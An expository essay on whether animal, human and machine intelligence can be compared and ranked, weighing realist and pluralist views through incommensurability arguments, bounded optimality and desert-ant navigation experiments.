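# Whether different kinds of intelligence can be compared and ranked

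## One intelligence or many: the two positions

Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all study what they call intelligence, but they disagree about whether it is one thing. Some think animals, people and machines have a single capacity in different amounts, so a good enough test could rank them. Others think there are many intelligences, each suited to a particular body and way of life, and that no measure covers them all. The debate began in the early twentieth century and was first about human abilities. Research on animal minds and artificial intelligence (AI) has since extended it to creatures and machines that differ from one another far more than any two people do.

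A desert ant, an octopus and a chess program make a convenient test case.

The ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, where there is very little to steer by. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, desert ants of its kind may wander up to 1,200 metres from the nest and then walk straight home. They do this by path integration, keeping a running record of their distance and direction from the starting point. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and then 40 metres north must head roughly south-west for 50 metres. It gets direction mainly from the sun and the polarisation of the sky, and distance from something like a step counter. The ant also uses landmarks. Jiang and Knaden (2026), in *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing*, caught homing ants and released them near other colonies' nests. The ants walked up to an unfamiliar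 nest hill when it was about the size of their own, and fewer did so when it was bigger or smaller. Of 22 ants whose own nest had no hill, only one went as far as the foot of another nest's hill.

Octopuses are good at a different kind of task, manipulating objects. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, gave seven common octopuses an L-shaped box with food inside. To get the food, the animals had to bring the box through a tight hole in a partition. Octopuses pull hard on objects they grab, but pulling alone failed here, and they had to lever the box around its corner. The researchers then made the partition opaque, turned the box upside down, and finally varied its position at random. All seven animals mastered every stage. The octopus nervous system is quite unlike a human one. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, reports that it has about 500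 million neurons, some 350 million of them in the arms, and that the suckers of a severed arm still grasp at things for up to three hours.

The chess program beats Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human player in history. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that writing such a program is no longer particularly hard. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

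Which of the three ranks as the most intelligent seems to depend on the choice of tests. Many people would probably pick the octopus, because levering a box through a hole looks like what a person does with a puzzle. But a researcher who relied on an earlier lever-pulling task would have rated octopuses poorly, since, as Richter and colleagues recall, they failed to learn it. The *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring intelligent behaviour in animals warns that tasks designed for land vertebrates are difficult to adapt for octopuses. A homing test on bare salt would favour the ant, and a chess tournament would favour the program. This may be a practical problem that broader and better tests would solve, or it may be a sign that there is no single thing to measure.

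### Agents, environments and the general factor

An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, whether animal, human or machine. Its *environment* is what it acts on and receives perceptions and outcomes from. The ant's environment is the salt, the sky and the nest, while the chess program's is only the board and the other player's moves. A *cognitive strategy* is a way of turning perceptions and memory into action, such as path integration or searching through possible chess moves. Mathematically, a strategy is a *policy*, a rule that gives the next action for every history of perceptions and actions. *Embodiment* means the senses, limbs and bodily needs through which an agent meets its environment. How much embodiment matters is disputed. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* makes the strong claim that an animal's body and ecology determine how it explores and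 learns, and therefore what it knows and how it knows it.

The idea of a *general* intelligence owes most to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even where the subjects had little in common. He explained this by a general factor, *g*, together with a part peculiar to each test. In modern notation a person's standardised score on test *i* is

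*xᵢ* = *λᵢ g* + *eᵢ*

where the loading *λᵢ* is the strength of the test's dependence on *g*, and *eᵢ* is the part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. The general factor is thus a statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together.

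Correlations between test scores do not establish that *g* is a capacity inside people's heads. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations appears without any general capacity, provided that each test draws on its own random sample of many small, unrelated abilities. The scores correlate because the samples overlap. *g* also describes differences within a group whose members have all taken the same tests, so it cannot be worked out for a single animal with no comparison group. A factor that accounts for human scores is not direct evidence about chess programs.

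### Realism and pluralism

The names used here for the two positions come from Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard's *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025). *Intelligence realism* is the view that intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have and that researchers can measure across them. *Intelligence pluralism* is the view that there are many context-dependent intelligences, which no universal measure can capture. Each position makes claims about what intelligence is, how anyone can know it, and what researchers may do with it.

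| | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological claim | A single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems. | Intelligence consists of many computational processes that have no common measure. |
| Epistemological claim | Science can discover this process. | Researchers can understand each process only within its ecological and evolutionary context, because the context is part of what the process is. |
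| Methodological claim | Researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how well they approximate the process. | Comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless, because there is no universal standard. |

Realism is less rigid than it looks in the table. The name covers two commitments that philosophers usually keep apart: that intelligence really exists and that it is one thing. Somebody could believe in several real intelligences, but Oldenburg and colleagues join the two commitments because AI researchers who hold one tend to hold the other. Realists require only that different brains and programs approximate the same abstract objective, something like gaining as much as possible with the computing power available, so the "single process" can be a different algorithm in an ant and in a person. Realists also don't have to rank every system from lowest to highest,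 since different systems may be the best possible under different limits. They do have to accept that systems can be compared, because otherwise it would make no sense to call one nearer to the optimum than another.

Pluralists hold that context makes an agent's intelligence what it is, rather than merely hiding or distorting it. An octopus, for example, has most of its neurons in its arms. A pluralist concludes that its intelligence belongs to the whole arrangement of agent, body and environment, and that there is no octopus algorithm to extract from it. A realist can answer that one computation may well run across a brain and eight arms. The pluralist replies that the realist is already assuming that intelligence can be separated from the body, which is the point in dispute.

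Pluralists make a bolder argument about ants. They argue that ants and people are not solving one problem, "path planning", in different ways. Only an outside observer sees a common problem, on this view, while the ants just follow chemical gradients. This is wrong about the desert ant *Cataglyphis*, which Jiang and Knaden state does not use pheromone trails and relies mainly on path integration, with sights and smells as further cues. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* lists insects, crabs, spiders, birds and mammals, including humans, as animals that use path integration. The pluralists' favourite example of a strategy peculiar to one creature therefore involves a routine that people share, and it supports them less than they suppose. It does not refute pluralism, since pluralists accept that mathematics can describe both ant navigation and human planning, and deny only that one framework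 unifies all such descriptions.

Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that has survived evolution counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists would find other properties more useful, such as how dangerous an agent is to others, how efficient it is given its body and environment, and how innovative it is compared with other agents. They add that these standards hold only for a specific set of species. Even so, calling one agent more innovative than another is a comparison across systems, and a pluralist who allows it has conceded that some such comparisons are worth making.

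Both views have older sources. The realist line runs from Spearman to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and proposed a single score for it. Pluralists can cite Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 for several distinct human intelligences, and research on embodied cognition. They can also cite Gerd Gigerenzer's work on ecological rationality, the idea that a rule of thumb should be judged by its fit with a particular environment. Some of these forerunners claimed much less than pluralism does. Gardner was dividing up the abilities of one species. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, in 1996, compared simple rules with statistical methods by counting correct answers, which presupposes a common measure at least within the task.

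### Positions in between

Oldenburg and colleagues present the two views as ends of a spectrum. They think researchers seldom state their position but reveal it through their methods and how they interpret results. In 2023, for instance, a team at Microsoft interpreted the wide range of skills of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence. Two years earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step in continuous progress toward general intelligence. More data of the same kind would not have settled this disagreement.

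A person can also be a realist on one question and a pluralist on another. Someone who believes that intelligence is one universal process may still test each domain separately, because nobody has a workable universal test yet. Someone who believes in many incommensurable intelligences may still try to break each one down into its component algorithms.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold a mixed position. They keep the notion of general intelligence and explain it much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to reach a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. But they reject a single scale for it, because there are a great many goals and environments and no privileged way to weight them. For any formula that yields a score, a rival formula that is about as plausible will yield a very different one. They still compare very different systems without such a scale, saying that chess programs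 are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric of narrowness.

Another middle position describes intelligent behaviour and leaves its underlying nature open. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is often enough general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive, all of which come in degrees. The description favours no species or kind of mechanism, and he does not claim that it picks out a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature regardless of people's interests. Researchers seem to hold a similar view of the outward signs of intelligence. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 people in fields from machine learning to neuroscience and found the most agreement on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. However, people can agree on these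 signs without agreeing that one capacity produces them. The respondents also disagreed about machines, with 29% regarding the language systems of the time as intelligent.

Doubts that human intelligence is general are a separate matter, although they often come up in the same argument. Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, maintain that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, able to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The critics answer that people never have enough of these and in practice handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Even if that is right, it does not make pluralism true, because the same critics propose to assess intelligence by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, and speeds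 can be compared.

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam go further than most pluralists. They regard intelligence as a label for a mixed set of traits that helped human ancestors survive, and argue that people apply it when a creature surprises them. A ground squirrel seems clever to an onlooker when it rubs itself with chewed snakeskin to mask its scent, but not when it freezes in front of a car, although freezing usually protects it from predators. The example is a good reason to distrust casual judgements about animals, but a weaker reason to think that nothing measurable lies behind them, since temperature is measurable even though people judge it poorly by touch.

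### Three pluralist claims

If the question about the ant, the octopus and the chess program has no answer, that is because some or all of the following claims are true:

1. Cognitive strategies have no common measure.
2. Nobody can therefore rank systems by intelligence.
3. Systems with different bodies probably cannot understand one another's intelligence as a whole.

All of these claims appear in a short passage on incommensurability, where Oldenburg and colleagues set out what pluralists believe without endorsing it. They describe both camps, call their paper a "targeted synthesis" of long-standing debates in psychology, philosophy and cognitive science, and say they have not resolved the dispute.

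Pluralists argue that every system has solutions suited to its own problems in its own environment, so a fair comparison would have to account for that exact pairing of agent and environment. But a standard made for one pairing fits no other, they argue, so applying it only compares the system with itself, and no ranking is possible. Realists object that one can still ask how well each agent does under its own constraints. Pluralists reply that this assumes the constraints and environments are comparable.

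The claim about mutual understanding is the most cautious of the three, made only "with a high likelihood", and it has the least support in the passage. The main evidence is that researchers took a very long time to credit octopuses with anything like intelligence, and probably still see them from a human perspective. But the same history also counts against the claim, because researchers did change their minds. They made progress when they replaced lever-pulling tasks with ones based on what octopuses already do, which is seize objects and explore them with their arms.

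## Incommensurable, incomparable and untranslatable

Lacking a common measure, lacking a ranking and lacking mutual understanding are separate problems, though pluralists infer the second from the first and then conclude that the third is probable. Two things are *incommensurable* if they have no common measure. They are *incomparable*, on the usual definition, if neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. They are *untranslatable* if nobody can fully express one in the terms of the other. A pair can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, as the oldest example shows.

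### The side and the diagonal

Greek mathematicians called two lengths commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both. Lines of 6 and 10 centimetres are commensurable, because a 2-centimetre unit goes three times into one and five times into the other. The side and the diagonal of a square share no unit, however small. Suppose that one did fit, *p* times into the diagonal and *q* times into the side, and cancel any common factor of *p* and *q*. By Pythagoras's theorem,

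*p*² = 2*q*²

so *p*² is even, and *p* must be even too, because odd numbers have odd squares. Write *p* as 2*a*. Then 4*a*² = 2*q*², which gives *q*² = 2*a*², so *q* is also even. But then *p* and *q* share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption that all common factors have gone.

The diagonal is still longer than the side, and we can estimate by how much. Norton's *Paradoxes of Impossibility* does this with whole numbers. If the side is 10 units long, the square of the diagonal is 200, so the diagonal is between 14 units (14² = 196) and 15 units (15² = 225) long. If the side is 100 units long, the diagonal is between 141 and 142. Smaller units can make this range as narrow as we like.

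Euclid's test for whether two lengths are incommensurable depends on ranking them at every step. Kindi (1994) draws attention to this procedure in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality*. One keeps subtracting the smaller length from the larger, then the remainder from the smaller length, and so on. If the lengths share a unit, the process ends. With a square's side of 1 and its diagonal, the remainders are about 0.414, 0.172 and 0.071, and they keep shrinking forever. Kindi also suggests why the word "incommensurability" came to sound like a threat to reason. The Greek *logos* meant both "ratio" and "reason", so later readers could take a length "without *logos*", which merely lacked a ratio, to be irrational in the everyday sense.

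The example helps realists less than it seems to, because a side and a diagonal are both lengths. Euclid's subtraction cannot be applied to a length and a weight. A pluralist can say that different minds are like a length and a weight, and Oldenburg and colleagues give examples of this kind when they set the navigation of migratory birds beside the social skills of elephant herds. However, elephants also navigate, and birds also deal with other birds. Their comparison takes a different ability from each animal, which is like comparing the length of one box with the weight of another and concluding that the boxes are incomparable. Minds may have no dimension in common, but that is a much stronger claim than that they have no common unit, and it needs its own argument.

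Whether two things have a common measure also depends on which measures people allow. The Greeks accepted only whole numbers as numbers. Once mathematicians accepted √2 as a number, they could state the exact length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side.

### Theories without a common language

In 1962 two philosophers of science, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, borrowed the word "incommensurable" to describe successive scientific theories. Kuhn (1983) recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that both wanted to show that terms such as "mass" and "element" often change their meaning when the theory changes. When this happens, some terms of one theory cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the other. Newtonian mass is conserved, for example, while Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy and back.

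Many readers concluded that such theories cannot be compared. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes Kuhn and Feyerabend as holding that the two concepts of mass are too different "to be compared at all". Both men rejected this reading, although Kuhn was partly responsible for it. His first account, according to *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993), suggested that supporters of rival theories could not communicate and had no objective standards to appeal to. In 1976 Kuhn replied with the example of a right triangle with two equal sides. The hypotenuse and side have no common unit, he wrote, but "the two can be compared to any required degree of precision".

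Two theories can be compared even when one can't be stated in the other's categories. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet and the earth as something else, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. Nobody can state "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's categories. Yet both theories predict where a planet will appear in the sky, and astronomers can directly compare the accuracy of those predictions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* points out.

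Feyerabend thought the differences of meaning went deeper, so that no prediction of one theory could formally contradict a prediction of its rival. He still thought experiments could favour one theory over the other. His example was Brownian motion, the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. The theory that heat is the motion of molecules predicted this randomness and the older thermodynamics could not explain it, which counted in favour of the molecular theory.

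The philosopher Harvey Siegel complained that Kuhn was saying theories can be compared but not compared. Sankey replies that Kuhn ruled out only a point-by-point comparison, in which one theory asserts exactly what the other denies. Scientists can still compare theories whose words differ in meaning if enough of the words refer to the same things.

Navigation is similar. A desert ant keeps a running record of distance and direction that may have no counterpart in the thoughts of a hiker with a map. But the ant has to get back to its nest however anyone describes what it is doing. An observer can measure how far from the nest it ends up, and how far the hiker ends up from the car park.

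By 1983 Kuhn had separated the three notions in his title. Sankey reports that Kuhn now called two theories incommensurable if no language exists into which both can be translated without loss. Most of their terms mean the same in both theories, and the exceptions are small clusters of terms defined through one another. For example, eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist can often say what they were referring to, but cannot translate "phlogiston" on its own, because its meaning depends on what they meant by "principle" and "element". People can still use the vocabulary the theories share to compare at least some of the theories' claims.

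People can also communicate across the gap, with some effort. In *The Road Since Structure*, an address published in 1991, Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. No single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true, because French divides floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and so on. But a French speaker can learn what English speakers call a mat. Historians learn the vocabulary of old chemistry in the same way, and Kuhn says this makes them bilinguals rather than translators. They have to remember which community they are talking to. Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of an untranslatable language makes sense, but Sankey replies in *Incommensurability* (2006) that Kuhn's claim is less extreme than the one Davidson attacked.

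Ants and octopuses have no theories to translate, so none of this applies to them directly. Kuhn did think that a system of categories exists before language and that animals have one. A crow and an octopus may therefore sort the objects around them into kinds that do not match. But Kuhn gives no reason to infer from such a mismatch that the two animals cannot be compared.

Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories is closer to the problem of ranking. He held that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but weigh them differently, so no neutral procedure would lead them all to the same theory (Samir Okasha has since examined this with the mathematics of voting). Anyone who tries to rank animals by memory, speed of learning and skill at handling objects faces the same difficulty. Kuhn concluded that reasonable people can disagree about which theory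 is better, not that the question is meaningless, and he thought it rational to prefer the theory that solves problems better.

### The small-improvement argument

Economists use these terms differently again. They call values *strongly commensurable* if one can say how much more one thing is worth than another, such as two and a half times as much, and *weakly commensurable* if one can only put them in order. Minerals, for example, can be ordered by hardness, with diamond above quartz because diamond scratches quartz, whatever the size of the difference. Euclid's standard example of incommensurable lengths is strongly commensurable in this sense, because the diagonal of a square is √2 times as long as its side. IQ scores give at best an order, because they only show where a person stands among others of the same age. Someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone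 who scores 70, and psychologists who rank people by IQ do so without a unit of intelligence.

Sometimes it seems that two things cannot even be ranked. Suppose someone is choosing between a job as a professor, with more freedom and security, and a job at a bank, with more money and excitement. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, raising the bank salary by five cents a year would make the bank job better. That is hard to believe, so the jobs were probably not equal. Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*.

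The same applies to a crow and an octopus. The improved crow does everything the first crow does, equally well, and also solves one more puzzle.

1. The crow is not more intelligent than the octopus, and the octopus is not more intelligent than the crow.
2. The improved crow is more intelligent than the crow.
3. The improved crow is not more intelligent than the octopus.
4. If the crow and the octopus were equally intelligent, anything more intelligent than the crow would be more intelligent than the octopus.
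5. So the crow and the octopus are not equally intelligent.

Together with the first premise, the conclusion means that neither animal is more intelligent and they are not equal either.

The second premise is hard to deny, and a pluralist who accepts it has accepted a comparison of intelligence, though only between two crows. The fourth premise is true only of exact equality, since two women can both be about as tall as a third even if one is a centimetre taller than the other. The argument therefore rules out only an exact tie, which nobody would expect between two such different animals.

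The weak premises are the first and third, that neither animal *is* more intelligent. The evidence is only that neither *seems* so. Two oddly shaped jars may look as if they hold the same amount of water, and adding a drop to one will not change that impression. Their contents are still comparable, since anyone can pour them into a measuring jug.

### Four explanations

Perhaps the crow and the octopus are like the jars, and people do not know which is more intelligent. When philosophers explain hard choices between jobs as ignorance of which is better, critics reply that it is hard to see what the hidden fact could be. There is far more that people might not know about animals, as the octopuses' failure at lever-pulling showed.

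But ignorance of what animals can do cannot be the whole explanation if the question would stay open after all the testing was finished. If both animals had taken every test anyone could devise and each had won about half, the only thing left to find out would be how much each test should count. If there is no correct set of weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel maintain, then no undiscovered fact would settle the question.

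Joseph Raz holds that the items in such cases really are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks the usual definition of incomparability leaves out a fourth relation, *parity*. Two things on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal.

Her main argument for parity carries over to animals. A crow so badly brain-damaged that it can learn nothing is clearly less intelligent than an octopus. Suppose the crow's abilities are restored in tiny steps until it is healthy. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the healthy crow must still be comparable with the octopus. Since it is not more, less or equally intelligent, the two must be on a par. Luke Elson objects that this looks like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to destroy a heap, yet taking away enough of them does. The objection is serious, and the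 chain of tiny steps probably does not prove that parity exists.

The starting point of the chain is still a problem for pluralists, because the octopus outranks the damaged crow even though their bodies and ways of life differ greatly. A pluralist could reply that the crow fails by the standards for crows, while the octopus succeeds by the standards for octopuses. But that reply still makes a comparison across species, of how well each animal meets its own standards.

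John Broome attributes cases like these to vagueness. "More intelligent" may have no sharp boundary, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. If so, it is indeterminate whether the crow is more intelligent than the octopus. Choosing particular tests and weights makes the phrase more precise and gives an answer, but a different and equally reasonable choice may give the opposite one. But on Raz's view, it is false that either animal is more intelligent, and choosing weights replaces the question with another.

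Vagueness seems the most plausible of the four explanations, at least once we have the test results. People learned to use the word "intelligent" for one another and for a few familiar animals, and they never had to decide how much levering a box counts against remembering where food is hidden. The small-improvement argument cannot show which explanation is right, because all four fit our impressions of the animals. Only incomparability and parity would mean that these two animals definitely cannot be ranked, and establishing either for this pair would not establish it for others.

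### From "no common measure" to "no ranking"

The three notions have quite different consequences for anyone who wants to rank minds.

| If two minds are | Nobody can | People may still be able to |
|---|---|---|
| incommensurable, in Euclid's sense | express their intelligence as whole numbers of one unit | say which has more, and roughly how much more |
| untranslatable | state everything about one in the terms of the other | compare their results, and learn the other's categories |
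| incomparable | put that pair in order of intelligence | rank other pairs, and compare these two on a single task |

A single incomparable pair rules out a complete ranking of all minds, but it does not establish the pluralist's claim that nobody can rank systems by intelligence at all.

Pluralists who infer "no ranking" from "no common measure" also need the premise that people can rank things only if the things have a common measure. If "measure" means a shared unit, the side and diagonal of a square are a counterexample. If it means a language that can express both things without loss, the predictions of Ptolemy and Copernicus are another. If it means any standard by which one thing might rank above another, the premise is true, but "cognitive strategies have no common measure" then means little more than that nobody can rank them, which was the conclusion.

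Pluralists have a separate argument for that conclusion. They say a fair comparison must take account of the exact pairing of agent and environment. But no comparison takes account of everything. When we measure the length of a line, we ignore the colour of the ink. If every detail counted, nobody could compare two ants from the same nest, because they have walked different routes, or even one ant's performance on two different days. Pluralists would have to explain which details an observer may ignore, and why these do not include the differences between an ant and an octopus.

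Their own example of the desert ant suggests how difficult that would be. Oldenburg and colleagues describe path integration as well suited to featureless ground but "catastrophically suboptimal" in a forest, where navigating by landmarks works better. The pluralists' conclusion that no strategy is best everywhere may well be right, but they reach it by ranking two strategies in the same forest.

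## Optimisation under constraints

Realists and pluralists both accept that path integration works well on a bare salt pan and badly in a forest, but they draw opposite conclusions. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate, only ways that suit particular creatures in particular places. Realists conclude that the best way depends on the circumstances, much as the best clothes depend on the weather. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

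1. Ants and people face the same abstract problem, which is to find their way when they are unsure where they are.
2. They face it under different constraints, such as eyesight, memory and terrain.
3. For each set of constraints, some strategy is best.
4. Ants and people each come close to the best strategy for their own constraints.
5. So both approximate one standard, the best performance possible under given constraints, and researchers can rank them by how closely they approximate it.

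Pluralists reply with an argument that Oldenburg and colleagues compress into two sentences:

1. Nobody can define a best strategy unless environments and constraints are commensurable.
2. Cognitive strategies, along with the environments and constraints they belong to, are incommensurable.
3. So there is no best strategy, and "the entire optimization framework breaks down".

Pluralists also deny that ants and people share a problem. Even if ants and people do share one, the reply is unclear about what has to be commensurable with what. Finding the best strategy for an ant requires comparing the things an ant could do, but it does not obviously require comparing the ant with a person.

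### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) precisely defines what it means to do as well as possible under constraints. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the best expected result, but outside trivial environments no agent has enough time to work out which action that is. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that real machines could meet, so they asked which *program* is best for the machine that has to run it.

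Their definition has four ingredients. There is a machine *M*, which can run a fixed set of programs. There is a set of environments **E**, with a probability *p*(*E*) for each environment in it. And there is a utility function *U*, which gives a number to every possible history of events. If machine *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*, some history results, and *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is its utility. The program's value over the whole set is the average

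*V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) = Σ *p*(*E*) *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

and the *bounded-optimal* program is the one with the highest value among all the programs that *M* can run. Some program must have the highest value, because the machine can hold only a finite number of them. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so it can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Few of these play legal chess, but at least one gets the best results under tournament conditions, even though nobody knows which.

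Russell and Subramanian give the example of a mail sorter, which has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address, with the numbers they use to illustrate their mathematics. The procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their decisions have a quality of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 6 seconds, the 5-second procedure is the best program, because the 7-second one never finishes. On a machine that runs twice as fast, the slowest procedure takes only 3.5 seconds, so it becomes the best and scores 0.7. The best program also depends on the environment. If the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure on the original machine finishes in time for only three letters in ten and scores 0.21 on average, while the 5-second procedure finishes in time for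 half of them and scores 0.25.

This requires a single scale for the mail sorter's own results, and probabilities that weight its environments. It doesn't require comparing the sorter with a chess computer, or letters with chess positions. The pluralists' first premise is therefore true if it concerns the outcomes for one agent, but not if it concerns different agents.

Pluralists can still object that any target for optimisation contains assumptions about what counts as useful and which constraints matter. This is harmless for the mail sorter, since its designers choose the target, and Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent. But an ant has no designer, so if biologists choose a utility function for it, they may be judging it by a human goal.

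### Costly thinking and simple rules

Psychologists have adapted the idea of optimisation to people, who also have limited time and memory. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version *resource rationality*. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), it places the cost of cognitive resources inside the agent's utility function. In simplified form, the best strategy is the one with the highest value of

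expected benefit of the result − cost of the thinking that produced it

If a decision is judged by both its quality and the time and computation it takes, a shopper who spends an hour choosing between two brands of salt may choose correctly and still do badly. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to groups that have to find their way home. A group has more computing resources than one animal, but they are spread over individuals who have to coordinate, so the trade-off between the quality of a decision and the resources it uses is different.

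*Ecological rationality*, which Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues developed, puts more weight on the environment. It holds that a simple rule can do very well if it fits the statistical structure of its surroundings. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Connecting behavioural biologists and psychologists*, describe an experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto asked people to predict which of two firms was more creditworthy. In one version, the best method was to use only the most reliable piece of evidence that distinguished the firms. In another, weighing all the evidence worked better. People got feedback after every choice for about an hour. Use of the simple rule rose from under 30% to about 70% of choices in the version where it worked better, and fell in the other.

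How good a decision rule looks can depend greatly on the environment, as a bee's rule for choosing flowers shows. The bee switches to another species of flower after finding a certain number of empty flowers in a row. A bee foraging alone in an experiment does worse with this rule than it could. But in a meadow full of competing bees, the same rule spreads them over the flowers so that no bee could do better by moving.

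Hutchinson and Gigerenzer conclude that an optimum makes sense only relative to an environment and a *currency*, the single quantity used to add up the outcomes of different activities. This agrees with Russell and Subramanian's definition, although the two groups have very different ideas about how minds work. The conclusion partly supports pluralists, because it means no strategy is best in the abstract. But Hutchinson and Gigerenzer also expect the same rule to appear across species and tasks wherever the statistical structure is similar, which would be surprising if each pairing of agent and environment had nothing in common with the others.

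### How the desert ant gets home, and when it fails

The ant's path integration amounts to keeping two running totals. If the ant takes a step of length *d* in direction *θ*, the totals change by

*x* → *x* + *d* cos *θ*
*y* → *y* + *d* sin *θ*

and the way home is always (−*x*, −*y*), which biologists call the *home vector*. The ant's nervous system need not store it in this form. Besides the sky and its own steps, the ant draws on the earth's magnetic field, the wind and the flow of the ground past its eyes. It also remembers the vector after it gets home, and can reverse it days later to return to a place where it found food.

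Because the vector depends on the ant's own movements, it goes wrong when somebody carries the ant. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes experiments in which researchers caught ants at a feeder 10 metres from the nest and released them about 100 metres away. The ants immediately ran the 10 metres their vector indicated, although this did not lead them to the nest. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* reports that when researchers carry an ant from a food site directly to its own nest entrance, it hurries away despite the nest smell and the nestmates running in and out. It does this because its vector returns to zero only once it is inside.

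Path integration also goes wrong when researchers don't interfere. Small errors build up over a long trip, so the ant may arrive near the nest but miss the entrance, which is often hard to see. It then walks in widening loops around the place where the nest should be.

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* follows a chemical gradient only over the last stretch of its journey home, although pluralists say that following such gradients is all ants do. Its nest gives off carbon dioxide, and the ant uses the plume to find the entrance. In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) tested how the plume interacts with the home vector, the ant's estimate of the direction and distance to its nest. They caught ants at a feeder 12 metres from the nest, let them walk 2 metres of the vector in a distant field, and then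 released them half a metre downwind of their own nest. Over 90% ignored the plume and walked away from the nest along the remaining 10 metres of the vector. Among ants that had first walked the whole vector, 97% followed the plume. An ant that only followed chemical gradients would have followed the plume in both cases.

Gradients do not explain the ants' shortcuts either. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* describes an experiment with 60 ants trained to visit two feeders through separate channels with plain grey walls. In the test, both feeders were gone, and each ant heading for the first one entered a channel where it could search to either side of that feeder's old position. Forty of the 60 ants made their first turn on the side of the other feeder, although no ant had ever walked directly from one feeder to the other. Ants that knew only one feeder searched about equally on both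 sides. The walls hid most of the sky, which distorts the ants' sense of direction by a known amount, and their searches were off target in the way expected from this distortion.

Many other ant species do follow pheromone trails, so pluralists could have chosen a better example. But that example would not show that ants have no navigation problem to solve, because an ant that follows a trail without any idea of home still either gets home or fails to. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer separate the process that produces behaviour from its outcome, and a very simple process can have an optimal outcome, as with the bees.

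It is harder to show that the desert ant's strategy is the best one available to it. Spehr and colleagues think that ants ignore plumes on the way home because a plume may come from another colony's nest. When the researchers released ants that were already searching for home near a foreign nest, a third of them went in, and the residents attacked them at once. But an ant that follows this rule may also stay out in deadly heat after reaching its own nest by accident. After an hour in the sun, 80% of the surviving ants still ignored the plume of their own nest, and twelve had died during the wait. In nature an ant seldom comes upon its own nest while its vector indicates that home is 10 metres away, so the rule probably does little harm. To prove that it is the best rule, somebody would have to compare it with others that an ant's brain could follow, and weigh deaths from heat against deaths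 in foreign nests.

The ant is also less tied to one strategy than the pluralists' forest example suggests. *Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants* describes *Cataglyphis* as using landmarks, ground texture and odour marks where available. In *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, ants that knew a route well followed their home vector for a shorter distance in an unfamiliar place than inexperienced ants did. Path integration alone would be a poor guide in a forest, but an ant with landmarks around it would not necessarily rely on it alone.

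### What an optimum requires

People who object that strategies or environments are not comparable may be thinking of comparisons between strategies in one environment, between activities in one agent's life, or between the results of different agents.

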